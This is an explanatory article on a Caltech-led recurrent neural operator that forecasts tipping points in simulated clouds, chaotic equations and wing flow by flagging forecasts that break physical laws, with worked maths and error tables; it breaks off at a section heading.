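# The Caltech-led deep-learning method for forecasting tipping points

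## What did the Caltech-led team report, and what is a tipping point?

On 15 October 2026 the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) announced a deep-learning method for forecasting tipping points. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change in conditions produces a large, abrupt and often hard-to-reverse change in a system. Climate scientists study several possible tipping points, including the collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the retreat of ice sheets and the breakup of low cloud over the oceans. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board devoted a brief to tipping points in June 2026, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026).

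Caltech's announcement, *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (2026), presents the work as key steps toward models that can predict irreversible shifts in climate and other systems. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It began as a preprint by Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023). The published version has seven authors: Miguel Liu-Schiaffini, Sze Chai Leung, Hyunji Jane Bae and Anima Anandkumar of Caltech; Clare Singer of the University of Colorado Boulder; and Nikola Kovachki and Kamyar Azizzadenesheli of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

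The method trains a neural network on a system's behaviour before any tipping point, runs the network forward in time, and raises an alarm when the network's predictions break a known law of physics by more than usual. The team tested it on two standard chaotic equations, a simplified model of low ocean clouds, and a simulated flow over a wing. All the data came from simulations. In the cloud model, the alarm came nearly two and a half years before the cloud disappeared.

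More than three years passed between the first preprint and the announcement. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues posted the first version on 17 August 2023, with tests on only the clouds and the two chaotic equations. These equations are the Lorenz-63 system, a highly simplified three-variable model of the atmosphere, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, whose solutions vary in both space and time. That version had six authors, including the Caltech climate scientist Tapio Schneider. In a revision of 6 January 2026, followed by another eight days later, the team added the wing and claimed that the method could forecast tipping points in faster, more turbulent flows than those in its training data. Leung and Bae were added as authors at that stage, while Schneider was no longer listed as an author but was thanked in the acknowledgements for discussion. The network's core design, which carries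 a memory of the past from one step to the next, is the same in both versions.

### A tipping point in one equation

One short equation contains most of what the term means:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, for example the strength of an ocean current in arbitrary units, and r is a control parameter representing outside conditions such as warming. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. In *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*, Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021) use this equation to model a single tipping element. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) presents a version with adjustable coefficients as a minimal model of ecosystems with two stable states and a rough model of ocean circulation and ice sheets.

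The system is at rest when dx/dt is zero, which happens when r = x³ − x. With r = 0, the resting states are x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1. A small nudge away from one of these states grows or shrinks at the rate 1 − 3x². At x = −1 and x = 1 this rate is −2, so the nudge dies away and the state is stable. At x = 0 it is +1, so the nudge grows and the system moves to one of the two stable states.

The changeover happens where 1 − 3x² = 0, at x = ±1/√3, or about ±0.577. Putting x = −1/√3 into r = x³ − x gives r = 2/(3√3), about 0.385, and x = +1/√3 gives about −0.385. Between these two values of r, the system has two stable states with an unstable one between them. At each end of the range, one stable state meets the unstable state and both vanish, leaving only the other stable state. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. More generally, a bifurcation is a value of a control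 parameter at which a system's stable states appear, vanish or change type.

The table gives the resting value of x as r rises slowly from −0.5 to 0.5, and then as r falls again.

| r | x while r rises | x while r falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

As r rises most of the way to the threshold, x increases only from −1.19 to −0.88. When r reaches 0.385, the lower state is at −0.577 and disappears. The only remaining stable state is at 1.155, so an arbitrarily small further rise in r moves x by about 1.73.

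Taking r back to 0.38 does not undo the jump. The lower state exists again, but the upper one is still stable, and the system stays there until r falls below −0.385. The upper state then vanishes and x drops to −1.155. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (2025) describes the same loop, with a jump up at one critical value of r and a drop at another.

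If the equation is dx/dt = r + bx − ax³, the thresholds are the folds at r = ±√(4b³/27a). *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* uses coefficients that put them near ±0.19. In a real system, researchers have to estimate the coefficients from data, and a 10 per cent error in b moves the threshold by about 15 per cent.

The jump also takes time. Suppose the system rests at r = 0.38, where x = −0.63, and r then steps up to 0.39 and stays there. The lower state no longer exists, but dx/dt is still very small near its old position. The system takes about 25 time units to climb from −0.63 to 0, then less than two more to reach 1. Someone watching only x would think the system tipped during the final rapid rise, long after r had crossed the threshold.

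### Bifurcation, noise and speed

Pushing a system slowly past a fold is only one way to tip it. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides tipping into three kinds by cause, and later work has largely kept this division.

Bifurcation-induced tipping is the case in the table, where conditions drift until the state that the system was following loses its stability.

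Noise-induced tipping can occur without any drift in r. If r stays at 0.3, short of the fold, the lower stable state is at −0.79 and the unstable state is at −0.34. A run of random disturbances that raises x by 0.45 therefore takes the system past the unstable state, and it then moves to the upper state by itself. At r = 0, the same escape requires a rise of 1. Noise tips a system more easily near a fold, but it can also do so far from one. Because the timing depends on chance, a forecaster can at most estimate the probability of tipping.

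Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, even though a stable state exists at every moment. Ashwin and colleagues give a simple example, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, in which μ is a fixed positive number and the condition λ rises at a constant rate v. For any fixed λ there is a stable state at x = −λ − √μ, so there is no bifurcation. As λ rises, that stable state moves. Writing y for x + λ gives dy/dt = y² − μ + v. If v is smaller than μ, y can settle at −√(μ − v), so x follows the moving state at a constant distance. If v is larger than μ, dy/dt is positive for every y, and x grows without bound. With μ = 1, a system that starts in its stable state keeps following it at a rate of 0.9 but not at 1.1.

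In *To tip or not to tip*, Reyk Börner and Henk Dijkstra of Utrecht University produced all three kinds of tipping in one toy model with a fold at a forcing of 1. In the rate-induced case, they raised the forcing to 0.7 and stopped. The system kept up when the rise took 200 time units, but when it took about 143, the system tipped at a level of forcing that had been harmless in the slower run. They also let the forcing briefly overshoot the fold and come back, and the system recovered if the overshoot was small enough.

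The type of tipping determines what a warning method can detect. A system drifting toward a fold changes its behaviour before it tips, and statistical early warning signals such as rising variance can pick up that change. When a random kick tips a system under constant conditions, there is no such gradual change to detect. In rate-induced tipping, the level of the forcing is a poor guide, and its speed matters more. The Caltech-led team's cloud and wing tests both involve drift, with carbon dioxide rising in the cloud model and the wing tilting steadily further into the flow. The results therefore apply to tipping under changing conditions, and much less to tipping by chance alone.

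### Chaos and changing conditions

With r fixed, the one-variable equation settles down, and anyone who knows the equation can compute its future. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until detailed prediction fails. The growth is typically exponential, so better measurement helps only a little. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only ten days.

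In many chaotic systems whose governing conditions stay constant, the long-run statistics stay constant too: how often each state occurs, how large the swings are, and how long they last. This is why a forecaster can give the typical range of weather for a season next year, even though they cannot predict the weather on a particular date. In a non-stationary system, the governing conditions change over time, so past statistics do not describe the future. *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics* (Patel and Ott, 2022) defines a tipping point in such a system as a rapid change in its statistical behaviour, both in kind and in amount, as a parameter drifts through a critical region.

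On the upward leg of the table, x rises smoothly from −1.19 to −0.88 by r = 0.2. A straight line through the last two of these points predicts about −0.70 at r = 0.5, but the true value is 1.19. The data up to r = 0.2 don't include the upper state, so even a network that had learned them perfectly would have no basis for predicting it. The climate poses the same problem because, as Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues point out, the roughly forty years of historical data contain no tipping points to learn from. They therefore train their network only on pre-tipping data.

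The obvious alternative is to simulate the governing equations directly, which works when the equations are known and take little computation to solve. For the atmosphere or the ocean, this requires running a numerical solver over long periods, which takes a great deal of computation. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues note that researchers often reduce the computation by lowering the resolution or simulating only part of the domain, which can make the results less accurate or less general.

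### How broadly the paper uses the term

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues define tipping points loosely, as "abrupt, drastic, and often irreversible changes" in the evolution of a system, which allows for changes that reverse easily. Caltech's summary omits "often", but the paper's looser wording fits the tests better. In the cloud model, lowering carbon dioxide does not immediately bring the clouds back, so there is hysteresis of the kind in the table. For the wing, the team defines stall as a rapid drop in lift for a small increase in angle, without specifying whether the lift returns when the angle is reduced.

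Scientists disagree about what counts as a tipping point. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Börner and Dijkstra argue that the definition should require neither abruptness nor irreversibility. An ice sheet can tip too slowly for any human to call the change abrupt, and even a linear system, which cannot have a tipping point, may not return along the same path if it responds slowly. They would define tipping as a lasting, self-reinforcing nonlinear change. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, are stricter about persistence. They require self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and a change that is difficult to reverse, and they call the change an important transition if one of these is weak or absent. The cloud model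 fits their definition better than the wing does.

The broad definition of a tipping point has little effect on the forecasting method, which raises an alarm when its predictions violate physical constraints, whatever kind of change lies ahead. The definition matters more to people responding to the alarm, because a loss of lift that a pilot can reverse calls for a different response than a loss of cloud that may persist after its cause is gone.

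"Tipping point" can also mean either the threshold or the event. The team's method forecasts when the system's behaviour will change. Börner and Dijkstra warn against treating that moment as the crossing of the threshold, because a slow system can tip long after conditions have passed the critical value. In the example with r = 0.39, the gap was about 25 time units, so an alarm 10 units before the jump would have come about 15 units after the crossing. Such an alarm might still be useful, since their overshoot run recovered when the forcing came back down in time.

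## How does the network learn a system that keeps changing?

The team's network, the recurrent neural operator (RNO), takes in the state of a system over one time interval (ΔT) and predicts its state over the next. It combines two older designs. A neural operator works on whole functions, such as the velocity of the air at every point around a wing. A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a memory from step to step, but works only on fixed-length lists of numbers.

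### Why an ordinary network works on only one grid

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to known examples. In the most basic kind of layer, output number j, before the nonlinear function, is

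gⱼ = Σᵢ Kⱼᵢ fᵢ + bⱼ

Here fᵢ is input number i, Kⱼᵢ is the weight connecting it to output j, and bⱼ is a constant. Suppose the inputs are temperatures at four points along a metal rod, and the outputs are the temperatures at the same points a minute later. The layer then has 16 weights. With eight points it would need 64, and training on four points provides no values for the other 48. Yet the rod has a temperature at every point, regardless of how many are measured.

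Neural operators get around this by learning a function in place of the table of weights. As Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2025) explain in *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, a function K(x, y), known as the kernel, supplies a weight for any pair of points x and y. Each term in the sum also includes Δᵢ, the width of the piece of rod that the point xᵢ represents:

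g(y) = Σᵢ K(xᵢ, y) f(xᵢ) Δᵢ + b(y) ≈ ∫ K(x, y) f(x) dx + b(y)

The widths keep the sum from growing with the number of points. For example, if f(x) = x² on a rod of length 1, with K = 1 and b = 0, the values of f at the midpoints of four equal pieces add up to 1.31, and at the midpoints of eight pieces they add up to 2.66, roughly double. With the widths included, the sums are 0.328 and 0.332, and finer grids bring them closer to the integral, 1/3. The same finite set of learned parameters defines K on every grid.

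### From input function to output function

A neural operator first lifts its input, which means that a small network turns the few physical values at each point into a longer list of numbers, called channels. In the RNO for the Lorenz-63 system, three variables become 48 channels. The same network acts on each point separately, so it works with any number of points. According to *Neural Operator* (2021), a general account of the design, lifting helps the later layers capture how distant points affect each other.

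Several integral layers follow. In the version that Li, Kovachki and colleagues introduced in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020), each layer turns a function v into a new function v′:

v′(x) = σ(W v(x) + ∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy)

W is a matrix of weights that acts only on the values at x, while the integral combines values from all the other points using a learned kernel κ. The fixed nonlinear function σ is essential because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer.

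Computing the integral directly on a grid of 1,000 points takes a million multiplications, because each of the 1,000 outputs depends on all 1,000 inputs. Li and colleagues reduce this number by letting the kernel depend only on the separation x − y. The integral is then a convolution, which becomes multiplication after a Fourier transform rewrites the function as a sum of waves, or modes. The layer transforms v, multiplies each mode by learned weights, and transforms the result back. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) notes that with the fast Fourier transform, the number of operations for N points grows as N log N instead of N². For 1,000 points, that is roughly 10,000 operations instead of a million.

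The layer also keeps only a limited number of the longest waves, so the number of weights depends on the number of modes, not the grid. For example, if a layer keeps modes up to 2, the input cos x + 0.5 cos 3x loses its second term in the Fourier part. Fine detail can still pass through the term W v(x), which bypasses the cut. The nonlinear function also creates shorter waves, just as squaring cos x gives ½ + ½ cos 2x. Li and colleagues found that 12 modes per dimension were enough for all their tasks. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues used between 20 and 64, and they recommend more modes for turbulent flows, which have more fine structure. The Lorenz-63 system has no spatial dimension, so its waves run over time within the interval.

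The final stage is projection, in which another small network, again acting at each point separately, turns the channels back into physical variables.

This design lets a neural operator run on any grid, but the results on a new grid may still be inaccurate. Berner and colleagues trained a Fourier neural operator on simulated fluid flow at a resolution of 128 and found about the same error at higher and lower resolutions. A U-Net, a type of network common in image processing, did well only at 128. But *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (2025) reports that the neural operators it tested were inaccurate away from their training resolution and prone to aliasing, in which waves too short for the grid show up as longer ones. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) reports both successes and failures. Among the failures,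 Fourier neural operators could not reproduce a flow at frequencies missing from the training data.

These results are easier to reconcile if the training data contain all the important detail in some cases but not in others. If the training grid missed important small eddies in a flow, a finer grid can represent them, but the network still hasn't learned how they behave. Berner and colleagues accept that every such network has a minimum resolution below which its errors can't be controlled. The Caltech-led results depend little on this dispute, because the team sampled the training and test data at the same time step in the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky tests.

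### Adding a memory

The neural operator described so far predicts the next interval from the present one alone, so it can miss important information when conditions are drifting. In the one-variable equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, a resting value of x = −1.09 implies that r is about −0.2, but it doesn't show whether r is rising or falling, or how fast. Earlier values of x would show that. The RNO receives the system's state but not the control parameter, so any information about the drift has to come from the sequence of states.

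The RNO stores this history in a hidden function h, with values at every point in space and time within the interval. At each step it combines h with the current input u to produce a new hidden function, h′. The formulas follow the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a widely used kind of RNN. The first one gives the reset gate:

r = σ(K₁u + K₂h + b₁)

In this formula r is the gate and has nothing to do with the control parameter. K₁ and K₂ are Fourier layers of the kind described above, and b₁ is a learned function. The function σ is now the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The update gate has the same form, with its own weights:

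z = σ(K₃u + K₄h + b₂)

Next comes the candidate state, a proposal for the new memory:

c = φ(K₅u + K₆(r·h) + b₃)

The dot means pointwise multiplication. Where r is close to 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input, and where r is close to 1, the old memory also enters in full. The function φ leaves positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to about −1.76.

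The new hidden function is a mixture of the old memory and the candidate:

h′ = (1 − z)·h + z·c

If the old value at some point is 2 and the candidate is 5, then z = 0.1 gives 2.3 and z = 0.9 gives 4.7. The update gate therefore controls how long the memory lasts. After ten steps with z at 0.1, 35 per cent of the original value remains in the mixture, compared with 0.1 per cent if z is 0.5 throughout. Different channels can have different values of z, so one can retain a slow trend while another follows rapid fluctuations.

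In a standard GRU, u and h are vectors and K₁ to K₆ are weight matrices. The RNO replaces the vectors with functions and the matrices with Fourier layers. The gates also become functions, so the network can keep its old memory in one part of a flow while overwriting it in another. A standard GRU also usually uses the hyperbolic tangent for φ, which limits the candidate to values between −1 and 1.

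The complete network lifts its input, passes it through a stack of three to five of these recurrent cells, and projects the result. Each cell passes its new hidden function to the next cell in the stack and also uses it as its own memory at the next time step.

### Warm-up, prediction and training

At the start of a run, the network's memory contains only a general starting function learned in training and no information about the particular trajectory. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues found that this tends to make the first predictions poor. They therefore begin with a warm-up phase, in which they give the network the true states for a few intervals to build up its memory and discard its predictions. They used four intervals for the wing and five for the other systems. In the cloud model, five intervals of 0.36 years each cover 1.8 years of history. They report that between three and ten intervals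 worked well for most systems, and that the exact number often made little difference.

In the prediction phase, the network uses its prediction for one interval, instead of the true state, as its input for the next. It repeats this until it reaches the lead time (T), which is how far ahead the team wants to look. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky tipping test, the interval is 1.6 time units and the lead time is 16, so the network makes ten predictions in a row, all but the first from its own output.

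Small errors can grow quickly under this feedback. An error of 0.3 per cent that increases by half at every step reaches 39 per cent after twelve steps. Berner and colleagues describe a further problem: a network trained only on true states has never seen its own slightly wrong outputs as inputs, and over a long run it can become unstable. One solution is to feed outputs back during training as well. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues do this with a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, that adds up the errors over M steps:

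ℓ = Σₙ λₙ ‖uₙ − ûₙ‖, with n running from 1 to M

Here uₙ is the true state n steps ahead, ûₙ is the prediction, and the double bars denote the overall size of the difference. The factors λₙ weight each step, and the team set them all to 1. They used M = 12 for the Lorenz-63 system, 5 for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, 10 for the clouds and 3 for the wing. This loss compares predictions only with data; the physics loss, which measures violations of a physical law, is used after training.

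The team's tests on the Lorenz-63 system show how much it can help to train the RNN over several steps. After training on one step at a time, the RNN had a relative L2 error (the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the true state) of 0.0114 one step ahead, but 0.1644 two steps ahead. After training over eight steps (M = 8), its error was 0.0141 one step ahead, 0.0139 two steps ahead and only 0.0332 at 16 steps. Raising M to 12 slightly lowered the errors at 64 and 128 steps but increased the one-step error to 0.0532, which the team attributes to the optimisation settling on a worse solution. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues expect large values of M to help less in highly chaotic systems, where earlier states soon stop being a useful guide to later ones.

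### How accurate are its predictions?

A relative L2 error of 0 means the prediction matches the true field, and predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1. A prediction unrelated to the true field typically gives about 1.41 if both have the same magnitude and average zero.

The team compared the RNO with two baselines, a GRU-type RNN and the Markov neural operator (MNO), which several of the same researchers had introduced in 2022. The MNO carries no running memory, and its original version predicts the system's state at a later instant from its state at a single earlier one. To make the comparison fairer, the team had the MNO predict a whole interval from the previous interval, which gives it a short memory. They also tuned the size and training settings of all three networks.

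The errors for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation were:

| Steps ahead | RNO | MNO | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.0073 | 0.0481 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0150 | 0.1443 |
| 8 | 0.0419 | 0.2901 | 0.5488 |
| 12 | 0.1410 | 1.0751 | 0.9031 |
| 16 | 0.2919 | 1.2626 | 1.0031 |
| 20 | 0.4008 | 1.3772 | 1.1561 |

The tipping test on this equation looks ten steps ahead, so the results at 8 and 12 steps matter more than those at 20. At 8 steps the RNO's error is about 4 per cent, against 29 per cent for the MNO, and at 12 steps it is about 14 per cent, against 108 per cent. Memory therefore makes a large difference at the range where the team uses it. At 20 steps the RNO's error is 70.9 per cent lower than the MNO's, but by then both baselines do worse than predicting zero everywhere, and the RNO is off by 40 per cent of the size of the state. All three networks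 get much worse between four and eight steps, just beyond the five steps covered in training.

The RNO also does best on the Lorenz-63 system, but its lead shrinks at long range:

| Steps ahead | RNO | MNO | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0053 | 0.0156 | 0.0141 |
| 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0242 | 0.0139 |
| 4 | 0.0027 | 0.0311 | 0.0173 |
| 8 | 0.0028 | 0.0579 | 0.0150 |
| 16 | 0.0068 | 0.1035 | 0.0332 |
| 32 | 0.0434 | 0.1638 | 0.1096 |
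| 64 | 0.1549 | 0.2274 | 0.2366 |
| 128 | 0.2585 | 0.3114 | 0.3434 |

The MNO's error is 21 times the RNO's at eight steps but only 1.2 times at 128 steps. The team's tipping test on this system uses forecasts 200 steps ahead. The RNO's error is already 26 per cent after 128 steps, so it cannot predict the state accurately at 200. The alarm therefore has to depend on whether the predicted states obey the governing equations.

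In the 2023 preprint, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues wrote that the RNO outperforms RNNs and the MNO "by orders of magnitude" on the Lorenz-63 system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the cloud model. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural implies at least a hundred, but the largest ratio in the tables is about 47, against the RNN at four steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The largest against the MNO is 21. In an appendix to the revised version, they claim more narrowly that the RNO beats the MNO by at least an order of magnitude on the Lorenz-63 system at every range up to 32 steps. That holds at 4, 8 and 16 steps, but the ratio is 2.9 at one step, 7.3 at two and 3.8 at 32.

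The networks are much closer on the clouds and the wing. In the table below, Re is the Reynolds number, a measure of a flow's inertia relative to its viscosity. Flows with higher values tend to be more turbulent. The wake transition is a change in the flow behind the wing that comes before stall.

| Test | Steps ahead | RNO | MNO | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 1 | 0.0234 | 0.0246 | 0.0285 |
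| Clouds | 8 | 0.0614 | 0.0647 | 0.0645 |
| Clouds | 16 | 0.0852 | 0.0860 | 0.0868 |
| Wing, Re 5000, before wake transition | 5 | 0.0180 | 0.0173 | 0.0166 |
| Wing, Re 5000, before wake transition | 25 | 0.0631 | 0.0611 | 0.0621 |
| Wing, Re 5000, before stall | 2 | 0.0070 | 0.0105 | 0.1314 |
| Wing, Re 5000, before stall | 4 | 0.0165 | 0.0118 | 0.1341 |
| Wing, Re 5000, before stall | 8 | 0.0413 | 0.0146 | 0.1371 |

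In the cloud model, the RNO has the lowest error at every range, but its advantage over the MNO is only about 5 per cent at one step and 1 per cent at 16 steps. The carbon dioxide level in this model includes a random component that no network can predict, which may partly explain why the three networks' errors are so close.

For the wing at Re 1000, the RNO is slightly more accurate than the MNO, with errors of 0.0553 and 0.0603 at 25 steps. At Re 5000, before the wake transition, it is slightly less accurate than both baselines at every range reported. Before stall, it is more accurate than the MNO at two steps but less accurate from four steps on, and by eight steps its error is nearly three times as large. The team trained the networks over three steps, so the RNO is better within its training range and worse beyond it, possibly because its memory also stores its own mistaken predictions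 and carries them forward.

The RNN predicts poorly before stall, with an error of 13 per cent even at two steps. Working with functions seems to matter a great deal for this flow, whereas a running memory helps little or even makes predictions worse. The strong evidence that memory improves predictions of the state comes from the two standard equations.

### Memory, run time and training data

The RNO needs more memory and takes longer to run than the MNO. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues timed both on an NVIDIA P100, a graphics processor from 2016, and compared them with the numerical solvers that had generated the data. The times are for one complete trajectory.

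| System | RNO memory | MNO memory | RNO time | MNO time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-63 | 8.1 MB | 1.9 MB | 30.8 s | 11.1 s | about 90 s |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | about 90 MB | about 7 MB | about 1.3 s | about 0.3 s | about 19 s |
| Clouds | 254 MB | 10 MB | 1.07 s | 0.22 s | about 100 s |

The gates account for most of the extra memory, because each recurrent cell contains six Fourier layers. The cloud network has five cells, so it has 30 Fourier layers. Each layer keeps 64 modes and has 128 channels, so it needs 64 × 128 × 128 complex numbers, or about a million. At eight bytes per number, the 30 layers take up about 252 MB, close to the reported total. An MNO with the same number of modes and channels has four layers and takes up 34 MB, though the team's best MNO for the clouds was even smaller. These sizes are modest for modern hardware, but they grow quickly with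 the number of modes and dimensions. The team suggests sharing weights between layers or using lower-precision numbers when memory is limited.

The RNO is about three times as fast as the solver on the Lorenz-63 system, 15 times as fast on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and 94 times as fast on the cloud model. These ratios depend heavily on how efficient the solver's code is. A Lorenz trajectory covers 800 time units in steps of 0.001, so the solver takes 800,000 steps through three short equations. A well-written compiled program can do that in under a second, much faster than either network.

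The solver also has to produce the training data first. At 100 seconds each, the 45 training trajectories for the clouds take 75 minutes, and the 100 calibration trajectories, which the team uses to set the alarm, take nearly three hours more. The network saves time overall only if people run it often enough. Its speed would be more useful for large systems, where each simulation is slow. Li and colleagues reported that their network took 0.005 seconds for a fluid flow on a 256 × 256 grid, compared with 2.2 seconds for a conventional solver. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues did not report timings for the wing, the largest system in their study.

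The team estimates that the network needs on the order of 1,000 training pairs for simple dynamics and 10,000 for complex dynamics, where a pair is one interval and the next. They call this a very coarse estimate that may not carry over to other systems. A 20-year cloud trajectory contains about 55 intervals, so 45 trajectories provide roughly 2,500 pairs without overlap, and fewer after the team removes everything past the tipping point. Forty years of real climate observations, divided the same way, would provide about 110 pairs. The data also have to be detailed enough to show the processes that drive the system. Otherwise, the same coarse input could lead to several different futures, and the network could not learn which one to predict even with more examples.

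## How does a broken law of physics become a warning?

The RNO cannot recognise a tipping point from past examples, because its training data contain none. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues instead check whether its forecasts are physically possible, using the physics loss, the measure of how far a forecast violates a chosen physical law. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network on data from before the tipping point.
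2. Set aside other pre-tipping data as a calibration set. Have the network forecast a time T ahead on these data, and compute the physics loss of each forecast.
3. From these losses, set a threshold that ordinary pre-tipping forecasts rarely exceed.
4. In use, give the network the latest true states, forecast T ahead and compute the physics loss. Repeat this as time passes.
5. The first time the loss exceeds the threshold, announce a tipping point T from now.

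In the cloud test, the lead time T is 2.45 years, so if the loss first crossed the threshold in year 10, the predicted tipping point would be at year 12.45. Each threshold applies to one network and one lead time, since forecasts further ahead usually contain larger errors. Only the first crossing counts, so the loss doesn't have to stay high. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, the loss fell again soon after the tipping point.

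Patel and Ott had earlier treated a jump in a network's prediction error as a sign of tipping. Unlike that error, the physics loss can be calculated without knowing the true outcome, because it depends only on the forecast and the physical law.

### What the physics loss measures

The laws in question can all take the form "some expression equals zero". For the one-variable equation from the first section, the expression is dx/dt − (r + x − x³). The physics loss of a forecast x̂ is the size of this expression when x̂ takes the place of x:

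ℓ = |dx̂/dt − (r + x̂ − x̂³)|

Suppose r = 0 and the network predicts that x will stay at −0.9. The predicted rate of change is 0, but the law gives 0 − 0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, so the loss is 0.171. If the network predicts that x will stay at −1, the loss is zero. For a field such as the velocity of air, the team computes the violation at every point and combines the values into one number.

The tests on the Lorenz-63 system and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation use the full governing equation as the law. For the clouds, the main test uses only conservation of mass. For the wing, the law is that the velocity field has zero divergence, meaning as much air flows into any small region as flows out. The team approximates derivatives from differences between neighbouring points, so even a true solution can have a small loss.

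Many laws contain the control parameter, so computing the loss requires its value, even though the RNO forecasts without it. The two chaotic equations have parameters that follow a known function of time, and the cloud loss takes the carbon dioxide level as an input, so the alarm in these three tests combines the network's forecast with outside knowledge of the changing conditions. The zero-divergence law for the wing contains no such parameter.

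A perfect forecast has zero loss, apart from numerical error, so a large loss means the forecast is wrong. But a wrong forecast can also have zero loss. With r = 0, both x = −1 and x = 1 satisfy the one-variable law, so the loss is zero even if the network predicts the wrong one. Partial laws rule out fewer errors. A uniform wind has zero divergence, so a network that predicted a uniform wind would pass the wing check however wrong the prediction was.

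### Why the loss should rise

A real system obeys the law throughout a tipping event. When x jumps from −0.577 to 1.155 in the one-variable equation, it moves quickly, but its speed still equals r + x − x³ at every moment. The network's predictions can break the law because it was trained to match pre-tipping data, which did not constrain its predictions elsewhere. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of the pre-tipping regime would become less accurate beyond the tipping point. They base this on experience with such models and do not prove it.

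Suppose a straight line replaces the network. The line is fitted to the resting states of x at r = 0 and r = 0.2, then used to predict x at other values of r. Suppose also that r rises so slowly that the predicted dx/dt is negligible. The table shows the physics loss of these predictions and of those made the same way for dx/dt = r − x − x³, which has exactly one stable state at every r and therefore never tips.

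| r | Loss, system that tips at r = 0.385 | Loss, system that never tips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.094 |

Both losses rise as r leaves the range of the data, and the loss for the system that tips doesn't jump at the tipping point. By r = 0.5, the loss is 14 times its value at r = 0.1 in that system, and 35 times in the one that doesn't tip. A neural network can fail much more abruptly than a line, especially if the system switches to a kind of motion absent from the training data. But a rise in the loss directly shows only that the forecast has gone wrong, and a tipping point is just one possible reason.

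The alarm therefore depends on the network failing to generalise once the system tips. Such failures are common. Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, reports that AI struggles to forecast events with no precedent in its training data. But the network must still generalise to all the pre-tipping conditions it will meet, so that it obeys the law until the system tips.

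If a network had learned the true law in full, its forecasts would obey that law before and after the tipping point, and the alarm would not go off. The Free Press Journal reported that Sarika Jalan's group at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore found evidence that a reservoir computer, a recurrent network in which only the output layer is trained, can learn the physical laws governing sudden changes and does not merely memorise past patterns. If a network had learned the full law, the lack of an alarm would do little harm, because the forecast itself would show the clouds vanishing or the lift dropping. A network that had learned to obey the law without learning where the system is going would be more dangerous, because it would produce plausible forecasts of continued stability with a low loss.

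Engineers can also build a law into a network. Sunbochen Tang, Navid Azizan and Themistoklis Sapsis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for chaotic systems, including Lorenz-63 (Chandler, 2026, *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*). They impose energy dissipation as a hard constraint, which guarantees that predictions stay bounded. An alarm that checked for unbounded growth would never go off for such a network, but one that checked the full Lorenz equations still could.

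In two dimensions, it is easy to build a network that cannot break the zero-divergence law. The network predicts a single function ψ, and the two velocity components are then ∂ψ/∂y and −∂ψ/∂x. The divergence is ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x, which is zero for any smooth ψ. Designers often want this property because it rules out one kind of impossible flow, but it would also disable the wing alarm, since there would be no violations to detect. Anyone who builds laws into a forecasting network this way has to leave out at least one for the alarm to check.

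The opposite error is an alarm in unfamiliar but harmless conditions, as in the right-hand column of the table. The team ran a control in which the wing never stalled, but they trained the networks on runs of the same kind, so it provides little evidence of how the alarm responds to harmless conditions absent from the training data.

### Setting the threshold

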